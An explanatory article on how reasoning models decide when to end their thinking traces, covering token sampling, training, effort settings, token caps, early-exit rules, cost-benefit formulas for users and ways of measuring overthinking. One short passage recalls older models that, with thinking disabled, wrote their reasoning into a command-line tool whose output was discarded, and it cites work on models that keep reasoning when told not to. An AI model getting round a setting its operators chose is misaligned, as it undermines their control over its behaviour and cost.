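# How Reasoning Models Decide When to Stop Thinking, and Whether Their Stopping Rules Serve Users

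## How a reasoning model's thinking comes to an end

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. When asked for the sum of the first fifty prime numbers, it may write pages of additions, corrections and double checks, most of which the user never sees, before giving a single number. People in the field call this process "thinking" and the resulting text the reasoning trace. OpenAI made the approach popular with its o1 model in September 2024, and most leading language models now work this way. Thinking takes time and money and often, but not always, improves the answer, so it matters when the model stops. Nobody sets the stopping point by hand for each question. The way the model produces text helps explain what does.

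### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often more than 100,000. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, a paper on cutting traces short, give it in this form:

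P(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ exp(z_y′ / T)

Here z_y is the score of token y, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. A ten-page trace takes several thousand such draws.

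The trace is ordinary text between two special tokens. One opens the trace, and the other, the end-of-thinking marker, closes it and starts the final answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka calls these markers cosmetic because developers could train the same model without them and would likely get similar results. He says their main use is to let software separate the trace from the answer and hide the trace. But the end-of-thinking marker is important for stopping because it is an entry in the model's vocabulary like any other. It has a score, and therefore a probability, at every position in the trace, and the thinking ends when the model samples it.

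Suppose the marker can appear only at paragraph breaks, and has a 5% chance at each. The average trace is then 1/0.05 = 20 paragraphs long. Individual traces vary enormously. Half of them end within 14 paragraphs, while nearly 5% run past 60, all on the same question with the same model. The average is also touchy: at a 4% chance it rises to 25 paragraphs. Temperature matters too. If the 5% holds at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative at each break is a single token that continues the trace, then lowering the temperature to 0.6 cuts the chance of stopping to about 0.7% and stretches the average to some 136 paragraphs. (0.6 is the value that Alibaba's Qwen team uses for thinking in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).)

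In real traces, the chance of stopping changes as the model writes. *The Termination Circuit*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, tracks the gap between the marker's score and the scores of competing tokens. The gap stays deeply negative even after the reasoning suffices for the answer, then jumps in a single step when the model writes its final answer sentence. Common sampling settings sharpen this contrast by excluding improbable tokens. The Qwen team's settings allow only the 20 most probable tokens, and of those only the ones within the top 95% of the probability, so a marker that ranks too low can't be drawn. Most of the random variation in a trace's length therefore probably comes from earlier draws, which determine whether the model writes down its answer or writes "wait" and begins another check.

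### A learned habit

A reasoning model learns when to stop thinking through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not from a rule an engineer wrote, such as "stop once the answer checks out". The Chinese company DeepSeek described this training publicly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a language model questions that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known results and coding tasks with test cases. The model generated 16 attempts at each question, each with its own reasoning and answer. An attempt earned reward only for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the start-of-thinking and end-of-thinking markers. The training then made the tokens in better-scoring attempts more probable and those in worse-scoring attempts less probable. The end-of-thinking marker is one of those tokens, so when it appeared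 in a successful attempt, it became slightly more likely to appear at similar points in later attempts.

That reward contains no term for length, but responses grew steadily longer during training as R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%. Length and performance both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on responses from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 training steps. A stopping habit that forms this way reflects the lengths that happened to go with correct answers to problems that could be marked. The training did not test whether that habit also suits somebody with a one-line question about a train ticket.

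DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a way for users to adjust how much it reasoned. According to Raschka, R1 wrote long responses even to simple prompts and had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off. OpenAI's o3-mini, released the same month, let users choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high, which changes how much the model tends to think. Qwen3, released in April 2025, let users turn thinking on or off within a single model. OpenAI's developer guide now lists seven effort levels, from "none" to "max", though some models accept only some of them.

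In the models that anyone can inspect, an effort setting is mostly a piece of text. Armin Ronacher points out in the blog post *What Is Reasoning* that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models receive a line such as "Reasoning: low" in their instructions. Developers have trained the model to write shorter traces after such a line, often by applying a per-token penalty that depends on the level. The setting changes how likely the model is to stop at any given point, but the stopping point is still sampled at random.

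### When the decision falls

In practice, a reasoning model's thinking ends in one of four ways. They differ in when the stopping point is decided, and so in how much of the reasoning can affect that decision.

| How thinking ends | When the decision falls | What the decision can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplies an empty thinking block, and no trace appears | Before generation | The request alone |
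| Software cuts the model off at a cap | In advance, as a number of tokens | A running count |
| The model emits the end-of-thinking marker | During generation | Everything in the text so far |
| An outside rule closes the trace early | During generation | Whatever signal the rule reads |

The software creates the empty block by writing an opening and a closing marker at the start of the response, before the model has produced anything. The model continues from there, and in its training examples an answer follows such a block. The Qwen team deliberately included these examples in Qwen3's training. Some developers don't offer the option to turn thinking off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with the effort set to "none", and Google provides no way to disable thinking in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

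Even when thinking can be switched off, a model with an empty thinking block may still have reasoned without leaving a trace there. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) compares six set-ups. Two encourage reasoning. The other four start with thinking simply switched off, then add a request for no explanation, then a stricter demand for only the answer. The last supplies the opening words of the answer sentence, which leaves the model little to do but fill in the result. Ronacher recalls that some older models, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it where the computer would discard it.

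Caps come in two forms, one of which limits only the thinking. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* documents serving software that counts tokens while the model is inside the trace and, once the count reaches the budget, forces the model to stop thinking and answer. With Qwen3, the software halts the trace at a threshold the user chooses and inserts a sentence written as if by the model, ending "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", followed by the closing marker. The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. According to the Qwen team, this ability appeared without any training aimed at it, once the model had learned both thinking and non-thinking modes. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model specifically for early stopping. As Raschka describes, its developers cut training traces at random lengths and kept the original final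 answers, so that the model practiced moving from unfinished reasoning to a reply.

The other form of cap limits the trace and answer together. If the trace uses up the allowance, the response breaks off, possibly before the answer begins. OpenAI warns developers that they can then pay for the reasoning and receive nothing visible, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. Some "budgets" are targets rather than caps. The thinking budgets that Google introduced with Gemini 2.5 guide the model towards a number of tokens, which it may overshoot or undershoot.

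Some small models are barely usable without a cap on their thinking. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never emitted the marker on a non-trivial fraction of prompts. Without a cap, the models kept reasoning until they filled the available space, and they scored close to zero. The evaluators set a limit of 32,000 tokens, which they call generous but arbitrary. A cap like this stops runaway traces, but it applies regardless of their content, so it can just as easily cut off a trace one line short of the solution.

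Only a decision made during generation can respond to how the work is going. Usually the model makes that decision itself by sampling the end-of-thinking marker. In some systems, the model's output also determines whether a trace begins at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes thinking as adaptive: a simple factual question may get an answer with no trace, a difficult debugging task gets a long trace, and no effort level guarantees a trace on every request.

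An outside rule, or early exit, watches the generation and closes the trace before the model does. The method in *ThinkBrake* is a clear example because it works directly on the probabilities. At the end of each sentence, the software compares the marker with the most probable other token, and inserts the marker if

log [ P(best other token) / P(marker) ] ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. Song and colleagues mostly set τ to 0.1, which means that the trace ends once the best way of continuing is no more than about 10.5% likelier than stopping. They show that, if the model always picks its top-scoring token, this amounts to adding a fixed bonus to the marker's score at sentence ends. In other words, the rule takes the model's existing habit and makes it slightly more eager to stop.

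Inserting the marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied early exits and found that the model sometimes keeps reasoning in what should be the answer, until it produces a second end-of-thinking marker. The more reasoning tokens the early exit had saved, the longer the stretch before that second marker. Counting only the tokens inside the official trace therefore overstates the saving, because some of the thinking has moved into the answer.

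### What users see and pay for

Users of the large commercial models see little of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's developer interface doesn't return the raw reasoning, Google offers summaries, and Anthropic's customers can have a summary or an empty field. All three companies charge for the full trace as output, whatever they display. OpenAI says a response typically uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which also take up room in the context window, the limit on how much text the model can handle at once. In a sample usage record from Anthropic's guide, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking, so about nine tenths of the output charge was for text that the customer could at best read in summary.

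The companies report the number of thinking tokens, so a developer can tell how long the model thought. It is much harder to tell from a count and a summary whether the second half of that thinking improved the answer. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can read the whole trace, and can also insert a closing marker at any point to see what answer the model gives. Song and colleagues used only downloadable models in their experiments.

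Costs can also change without any action by the user. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, written for customers who run Claude through Amazon's cloud, warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no thinking unless the request enabled it, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 has thinking on by default. An application that moves to the newer model with its requests unchanged therefore starts producing traces that its owner has to pay for.

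## Deciding what a good stopping point is for the user

Judging a stopping habit requires a measure of what each stop is worth to the person who asked the question. With the benefits and costs of thinking all in dollars, the user's net value after n tokens is

net value(n) = V · p(n) − c · n − w · t(n)

V is the worth of a right answer, and p(n) is the chance that the model answers correctly if it stops after n tokens. The price of one token is c, the price of an hour's waiting is w, and t(n) is the number of hours the model needs to write n tokens. The best stopping point is wherever this total peaks. A further stretch of thinking adds to the total only if

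V · (expected gain in p) > token cost of the stretch + waiting cost of the stretch

So the model should continue only while the expected gain from more thinking exceeds its cost. The tokens it has already written shouldn't affect the decision, because the user pays for them either way. The reward DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero matches this formula with both costs set to zero, so any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies any amount of thinking.

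### A worked break-even

Suppose that a right answer is worth $2, and that 1,000 tokens cost $0.01 and take 20 seconds to write. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the mean US wage across all occupations. At that rate, 20 seconds cost about $0.186, so the next 1,000 tokens cost the user $0.196. To be worth it, they must raise the chance of a right answer by at least 0.196 / 2, or about 9.8 percentage points. If nobody is waiting, as when a job runs overnight, they cost only $0.01 and need to raise it by just 0.5 points.

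The table applies these prices to an invented question on which each further 1,000 tokens help less than the last.

| Tokens of thinking | Chance of a right answer | Net value, user waiting | Net value, nobody waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 1,000 | 60% | $1.00 | $1.19 |
| 2,000 | 72% | **$1.05** | $1.42 |
| 3,000 | 79% | $0.99 | $1.55 |
| 4,000 | 83% | $0.87 | $1.62 |
| 5,000 | 85% | $0.72 | $1.65 |
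| 6,000 | 86% | $0.54 | **$1.66** |
| 7,000 | 86.2% | $0.35 | $1.65 |

The best stopping point is 2,000 tokens for the person at the screen and 6,000 for the overnight job. Always stopping at 4,000 is wrong for both, but it costs the person at the screen 17 cents and the overnight job only 4. When someone is waiting, speed matters far more than the token price. Halving the price of tokens lowers the 9.8-point threshold to 9.6, while doubling the speed lowers it to 5.2.

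Sun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the cost of a whole task:

full cost = API bill + w · N / (3600 · r)

The API bill is what the provider charges, N is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, r is its speed in tokens per second, and 3600 converts seconds to hours. In tests of models working as agents, which run commands and carry out a task over many steps, waiting made up roughly 58% to 98% of the full cost. On one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest tested effort had an average API bill of $1.24. Including about six minutes of waiting raised the cost to $4.62. If that time were valued at the mean wage of a US software developer, $71.20 an hour, the total would be about $8.40.

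The estimate assumes that the user can do nothing else while the model writes, so it overstates the cost for anyone who gets on with other work. It also understates the cost by leaving out time spent queueing, reading the prompt and running tools. Sun and colleagues cite research showing that people who use coding agents still wait idly, and that switching between tasks has its own drawbacks. Most users probably fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. Someone who loses a quarter of the waiting time would need a gain of about 2.8 points from the next 1,000 tokens.

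### The value of a computation

The rule is much older than language models. In 1968 I. J. Good and J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by how much they could be expected to improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea from the late 1980s, partly to control how game-playing programs search for a move. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as

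VOC(c, b) = E[ max E[U(a′) | b′] − max E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

Here b is the reasoner's current beliefs, c is a computation it could perform, and b′ is its beliefs afterwards. U(a) is the utility of action a, and each "max" selects the action that looks best at that moment. The value of a computation is therefore the expected improvement in the chosen action, minus the cost. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, gives the ideal procedure, which is to keep performing the highest-value computation until every value is negative, then take the action that currently looks best. For a reasoning model, the action is the answer and a computation is another stretch of the trace.

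Thinking that can't change the answer has no value, even if it is reassuring to read. When a model has added up the first fifty primes and starts adding them again, the second sum helps the user only if it might correct an error in the first.

Mathematicians call the choice of when to stop making costly observations an optimal stopping problem. In a classic example, Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, an inspector examines items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) combined the two lines of work and proved that the best rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the $2 example, a model with a 60% chance of being right could gain at most $0.80 from certainty, so the ideal rule would add at most about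 4,100 tokens on average with someone waiting, or 80,000 with nobody waiting.

Individual questions can run far longer than that. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, a reasoner chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes, with a small penalty for each simulation. Its estimate of that option depends only on how many more successes than failures it has seen. Whenever the two counts are equal, the estimate is back where it started, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. A single very long trace is therefore weak evidence of a bad stopping rule, and tests have to look at averages over many questions.

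### Why looking one step ahead can stop too soon

Calculating the true value of a computation means considering every sequence of computations that might follow it, which is rarely feasible. The usual shortcut is to value each step as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this shortcut in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. But they showed that the shortcut's assumption is "untenable in general".

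A rule that looks only one step ahead fails when steps help only in combination. Suppose a model is halfway through a proof. The next 1,000 tokens won't improve its answer, but the 1,000 after that will complete the proof and raise the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points. With the user waiting, the first step costs $0.196 and has no benefit on its own, so a one-step rule stops there. The two steps together cost $0.39 and have a benefit of $0.60, so a two-step rule would continue. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that people can safely stay, but two or more could be.

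Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best possible rule would continue too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. The proof assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are sound. A model that overestimates what more thinking will achieve can still think for too long under either rule. The one-step rule matches the best possible rule when returns diminish steadily, as in the table above.

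Callaway and colleagues measured how much one-step look-ahead loses on a simple yes-or-no prediction. Each computation gave one noisy piece of evidence and took a fixed amount off the score, and the final prediction earned +1 if right and −1 if wrong. They trained a rule that weighed the one-step value against the value of perfect information. Wherever the ideal policy involved more than one observation, the trained rule did between 6.8% and 35.8% better than one-step look-ahead. The one-step value alone captured the true value of continuing when the deduction for each computation was large, but the rule gave more weight to the value of perfect information when the deduction was small. If the same holds for reasoning models, a one-step rule would do the least harm when a user is waiting at a screen and the most in an overnight job, where a long stretch without visible progress is acceptable.

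### Turning the idea into a training reward

De Sabbata and colleagues built the value of computation into the training of two small Llama models. They scored each reasoning trace by

reward = log P(right answer | question, trace) − log P(right answer | question) − γ · (tokens in the trace)

The first two terms measure how much reading the trace raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The last term penalizes length, with γ set to 0.1. For each question, the model wrote four traces. The researchers discarded those that scored below the average for that question, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the cycle five times. They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that uses a similar loop but rewards only correct answers.

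The new reward cut output by 23% on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 32% on the 8-billion one, while accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. The smaller model also learned to adapt its reasoning length to the question's difficulty. Its traces for easy questions (those it could already answer without reasoning) were 50% shorter than its traces for hard ones, up from 34% with STaR. On the larger model, this difference was 36% with either method, so it had learned to write less on easy and hard questions alike.

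This reward differs from the user's net value in two ways. First, the researchers chose γ to bring the two sides of the formula to a similar scale, and it has no connection with what tokens or waiting cost anyone. Later length penalties also assign a cost to tokens, which raises the same question of whose cost it is. Second, the logarithm gives equal credit for raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% and from 45% to 90%, because both are doublings. For the user with a $2 question, the first improvement is worth two cents and the second is worth 90 cents.

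The tokens saved can also be worth less than the accuracy lost. On a broad knowledge test that was not part of the training, the larger model used 43 fewer tokens per question than with STaR, but its score was 36.4 instead of 40.2. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. But if accuracy really fell by even three percentage points, the user who values a correct answer at $2 would lose six cents per question. Saving 43 tokens is worth less than one cent, even when someone is waiting for the answer.

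### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The formula so far treats a wrong answer as worth nothing. Often it is worse than nothing, because somebody acts on it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put separate prices on errors and on refusals to answer:

reward = −(token cost + λ_L · delay + λ_E · error + λ_A · no answer)

"Error" and "no answer" each equal 1 when they happen and 0 otherwise. Each λ is the amount the user would pay to avoid one second of delay, one error or one missing answer. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs over $100, while a minute's delay costs perhaps $1. For search on a shopping site, an error costs about $1, but every tenth of a second matters because slow pages drive customers away.

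Suppose a wrong answer in the earlier example does $8 of damage. Each point of accuracy then earns part of the $2 and also avoids part of the $8, so the break-even gain when someone is waiting falls from 9.8 points to about 2. If the model can also say "I don't know" at no cost to the user, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

Thinking can then be valuable without making a single answer more accurate. Suppose a model is right on 85% of a batch of questions, and answering them all is worth an average of $0.50 a question. Another 1,000 tokens change none of the answers but let the model separate the three quarters that are 95% likely to be right from the quarter that are only 55% likely to be. By declining to answer the less reliable quarter, the model raises the average value to about $1.13, for an extra cost of less than $0.20. A test that only checked whether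 the answers had improved would count those tokens as wasted. The gain depends on the model estimating accurately how likely each answer is to be right and acting on that estimate. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that people find confidently wrong answers harder to catch, which would make misplaced confidence harmful in itself.

The price of an error is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from the average malpractice payout, about $500,000, and the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500. That gives $333 per error, though elsewhere in the same estimate they put it at about $1,000. Both figures cover only the cost of lawsuits. The "user" in their framework is the organization that deploys the model, and a patient with a missed cancer would put a very different price on the error.

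On hard competition mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, if delay cost nothing. When delay cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. They conclude that businesses automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, since errors are likely to cost far more than tokens. That seems right for a hospital, but less clearly so for a shopping site.

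### Users who can check the answer

Some users can tell at once whether an answer is right. A programmer with a good set of tests can run them, reject a failure and try again. For such a user, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, offer a natural measure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose nobody is waiting for the answer, and doubling the thinking from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%. A user who can't check the answer gains 20 cents in expected value for one extra cent, and should want the longer trace. A user with a free and reliable check does better with short attempts and retries, because the longer trace raises the cost of a correct answer from 1.7 cents to 2.9.

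The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If 60% is an average over some questions the model always gets right and others it always gets wrong, retrying doesn't help. Checking is also rarely free. Five minutes of reading at $33.54 an hour costs $2.80, more than the answer in the example is worth. Sun and colleagues point out that many deployments have no reliable check at all.

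Erol and colleagues also include the cost of hiring a human expert, which helps set V. If a competent person would supply the answer for $2, a right answer from the model can hardly be worth more than that. They found that whether reasoning is worth its cost depends heavily on the task. For two-digit addition, a correct answer from OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 23 times as much as one from a small Llama model without reasoning. For problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a human expert available as a fallback, the expected cost was $2.03 with o3-mini and $15.33 with the Llama model.

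### Accuracy on a benchmark

Most of the evidence on stopping comes from benchmarks, which measure p(n) but not the rest of the formula. They usually count every question equally and score a wrong answer the same as a blank. Their questions also have answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas the quality of a draft letter or a piece of advice is a matter of degree. For such requests, V · p(n) must be replaced by the expected value of the model's output if it stops at n.

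Even a correct benchmark result may matter little to a user, because the model may have looked up the official fix, and a new bug doesn't have one. When Sun and colleagues removed the project histories containing these fixes from one coding benchmark and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate at high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

Users can't easily work out p(n) from their own experience. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose necessity the buyer can't judge even after paying for it, such as an extra repair that a mechanic recommends. To find out whether the extra reasoning was needed, a user would have to run the same question with less thinking and check whether the answer stays the same, but users rarely have reason to pay for that comparison.

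## Testing for thinking that goes on too long

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after its answer has stopped improving. To find where that happened in a finished trace, testers need to know what the model would have answered if it had stopped earlier.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues named this problem "overthinking" in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked some of the first reasoning models to add 2 and 3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first was correct and took only 39. In later solutions, the model counted objects, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and repeated approaches it had already used.

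Chen and colleagues measured the waste with a score they called outcome efficiency:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) · Σ σ_i · (tokens up to the first right answer in response i) / (all tokens in response i)

N is the number of questions, and σ_i is 1 if response i contains a right answer anywhere and 0 otherwise. The response to 2 + 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 45.9% on elementary-school word problems and 51.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was right. Both models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

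The score has two weaknesses. It mixes waste with ordinary failure, so a model that writes one solution and stops gets an efficiency equal to its accuracy. It also counts only the answers the model writes down, though the model may be able to answer long before then. The amount of waste also varies by task. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) applied the same idea to problems about networks of points and lines, and found that models seldom continued for long after reaching the right answer.

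### Cutting the trace

Truncation probing makes the model answer at points where it would otherwise have kept thinking. The most thorough version comes from Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, and works like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate traces for each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
2. Software splits each trace at blank lines, then merges short neighboring pieces until they average about 256 tokens.
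3. At the end of every piece, the software keeps the trace up to that point, adds the end-of-thinking marker and has the model write 16 trial answers. It does the same with no trace at all and with the complete trace.
4. The share of right answers at each cut gives a curve of accuracy against thinking.

Let P(k) be the accuracy at cut k, L(k) the number of thinking tokens up to that cut, n the end of the trace, and k* the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Then

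Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy Degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

The ratio is the share of thinking that comes after the peak. The degradation is the accuracy lost between the peak and the end.

A made-up trace of 8,000 tokens splits into about 31 pieces, which means 32 cuts and 512 trial answers. Accuracy peaks at 90% after 3,000 tokens and falls to 80% by the end. The Overthinking Ratio is 1 − 3,000/8,000 = 62.5%, and the Accuracy Degradation is 10 points. At the prices used for the $2 question in the previous section, the last 5,000 tokens cost a waiting user $0.98 in tokens and time, plus $0.20 in lost accuracy. For an overnight job, the tokens cost only $0.05, so most of the loss comes from the drop in accuracy.

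Guan and colleagues ran the procedure on six downloadable models and 963 questions. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Right with no thinking | Right after full thinking | Thinking tokens | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH500 (easier competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 3,678 | **78.8%** | 1.8 points |
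| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | **17.0 points** |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy fell by 9.03 points over that stretch. Full thinking still nearly doubled the share of right answers compared with no thinking.

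The models wasted the most thinking on MATH500 but lost the least accuracy there. They could answer 69% of its questions without any thinking, so their accuracy often peaked early and then had little room to fall. Similarly, among the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the highest ratio, 74.4%, but the smallest loss, 5.6 points. Trimming the longest traces may therefore save a developer a lot of money without fixing many wrong answers.

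Chance also affects both measures. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed, on average, by 20 points in their ratio and 10 points in their loss.

The ratio also behaves oddly when a model gets a question wrong at every cut. The earliest "peak" is then at zero tokens, so the whole trace counts as overthinking. The thinking was useless, but there was no way to tell that before the model tried.

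### How much of the loss is real

Truncation probing can show a loss from further thinking when there was none, because it picks the most accurate cut in hindsight from noisy estimates. If thinking has no effect on a trace, the model might have a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 32 cuts. With 16 trial answers at each cut, it will get eight right on average, but at the luckiest cut it will typically get about 12 right, or 75%. The final cut still averages 50%, so the procedure will show a loss of about 25 points.

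This error is small when the model is nearly always right. If its accuracy is a constant 95%, the best cut can't score above 100%, so the false loss is at most 5 points. The error is largest when the chance of a right answer on a given trace is middling. That probably happens often on GPQA, where a model that is still unsure can guess among four options. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, a model has usually either worked out the answer or not. This may partly explain why GPQA shows over three times AIME's loss, although the models' final accuracy on the two is similar.

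Readers can estimate the size of the error from Guan and colleagues' robustness appendix, where they recalculated both measures using only some of the recorded trial answers.

| Trial answers per cut | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

Both measures shrink as the estimates improve, as they would if some of the peaks were due to chance. Sampling error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers, and the four losses lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against that quantity. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, roughly three quarters of the measured loss, and a ratio a little above half. The 95% interval that Guan and colleagues give for the loss, 8.4 to 9.7 points, doesn't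 account for the possibility of chance peaks, because they held the trial answers fixed when they calculated it.

A simpler measure, which doesn't require finding a peak in accuracy, supports the lower ratio. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the first step at which a trial answer matched the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In five models, between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after that step.

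More trial answers can't remove the bias that comes from choosing the best cut for each trace in hindsight. Suppose that halfway through a question, a model is equally likely to give the right answer or a wrong one. It continues, and half of its traces settle on the right answer and half on the wrong one. Average accuracy is 50% before and after, so the extra thinking did no harm. But the procedure records no loss on the traces that ended right and a 50-point loss on those that ended wrong, because stopping those halfway would have given 50% accuracy. The average recorded loss is therefore 25 points.

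No user could have gained those 25 points, because nothing at the halfway mark showed how a trace would end. The remaining 7 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on what better stopping could recover than to an estimate of it. Guan and colleagues also rely partly on this hindsight when they calculate limits for different stopping methods from the same data.

### Right answers that turn wrong

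In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves a right answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. They cut each reasoning trace at its line breaks and forced the model to give a single answer at every cut. They counted a question as harmed if the model answered correctly at any cut but not at the end of the full trace.

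The harmful rate averaged about 10% for models that answer questions about images. It was higher for text questions, at 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1 on GPQA, and 33.3% for both models on AIME 2025. However, the AIME percentages fit totals of 12 and 18 problems rather than the full 30, so 33.3% may represent only four problems for one model and six for the other.

These rates are probably too high, because a single lucky guess counts as having reached the right answer. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps, and a model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions. Among the image questions that models solved at some point, however, harmful overthinking affected 24% of the free-form ones and 11% of the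 multiple-choice ones. This suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation, but the two formats contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder.

The spoiled traces do show how answers go wrong. Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last cut that gave the right answer with the end of the trace in 4,842 cases from the image benchmarks. Usually the original model had misread the picture or drawn a conclusion that didn't follow. Calculation errors were never the most common kind. In one example, the original model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

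Stopping sooner didn't solve this problem. When Caldarella and colleagues ended each trace after the trial answer had stayed the same for two steps, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%. Such a rule can stop on a wrong answer that the model would have corrected. The reported harmful rate rose to 14.1%, and to 18.4% with a rule that waited for five steps. That rise is hard to trust, because accuracy and the harmful rate should add up to the share of questions answered correctly at some cut, and shorter traces can't increase that share. Yet under the five-step rule the sum was 82.7%, up from 76.6% with no early stopping.

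Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, ran a cleaner test that doesn't depend on how a trace ends. At any point t they compare two probabilities:

accuracy gained by stopping at t = π(t) − Φ(t)

Here π(t) is the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now, and Φ(t) is the chance that it will be right if the model continues. To estimate the difference, they checked a small DeepSeek model's answer every 512 tokens on MATH500 problems. They found 379 traces with a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens, and had the model continue four separate times from the earliest such point in each.

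Continuing to think lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points where continuing was tested, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In a larger set of repeated runs, ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of the traces that went from right to wrong.

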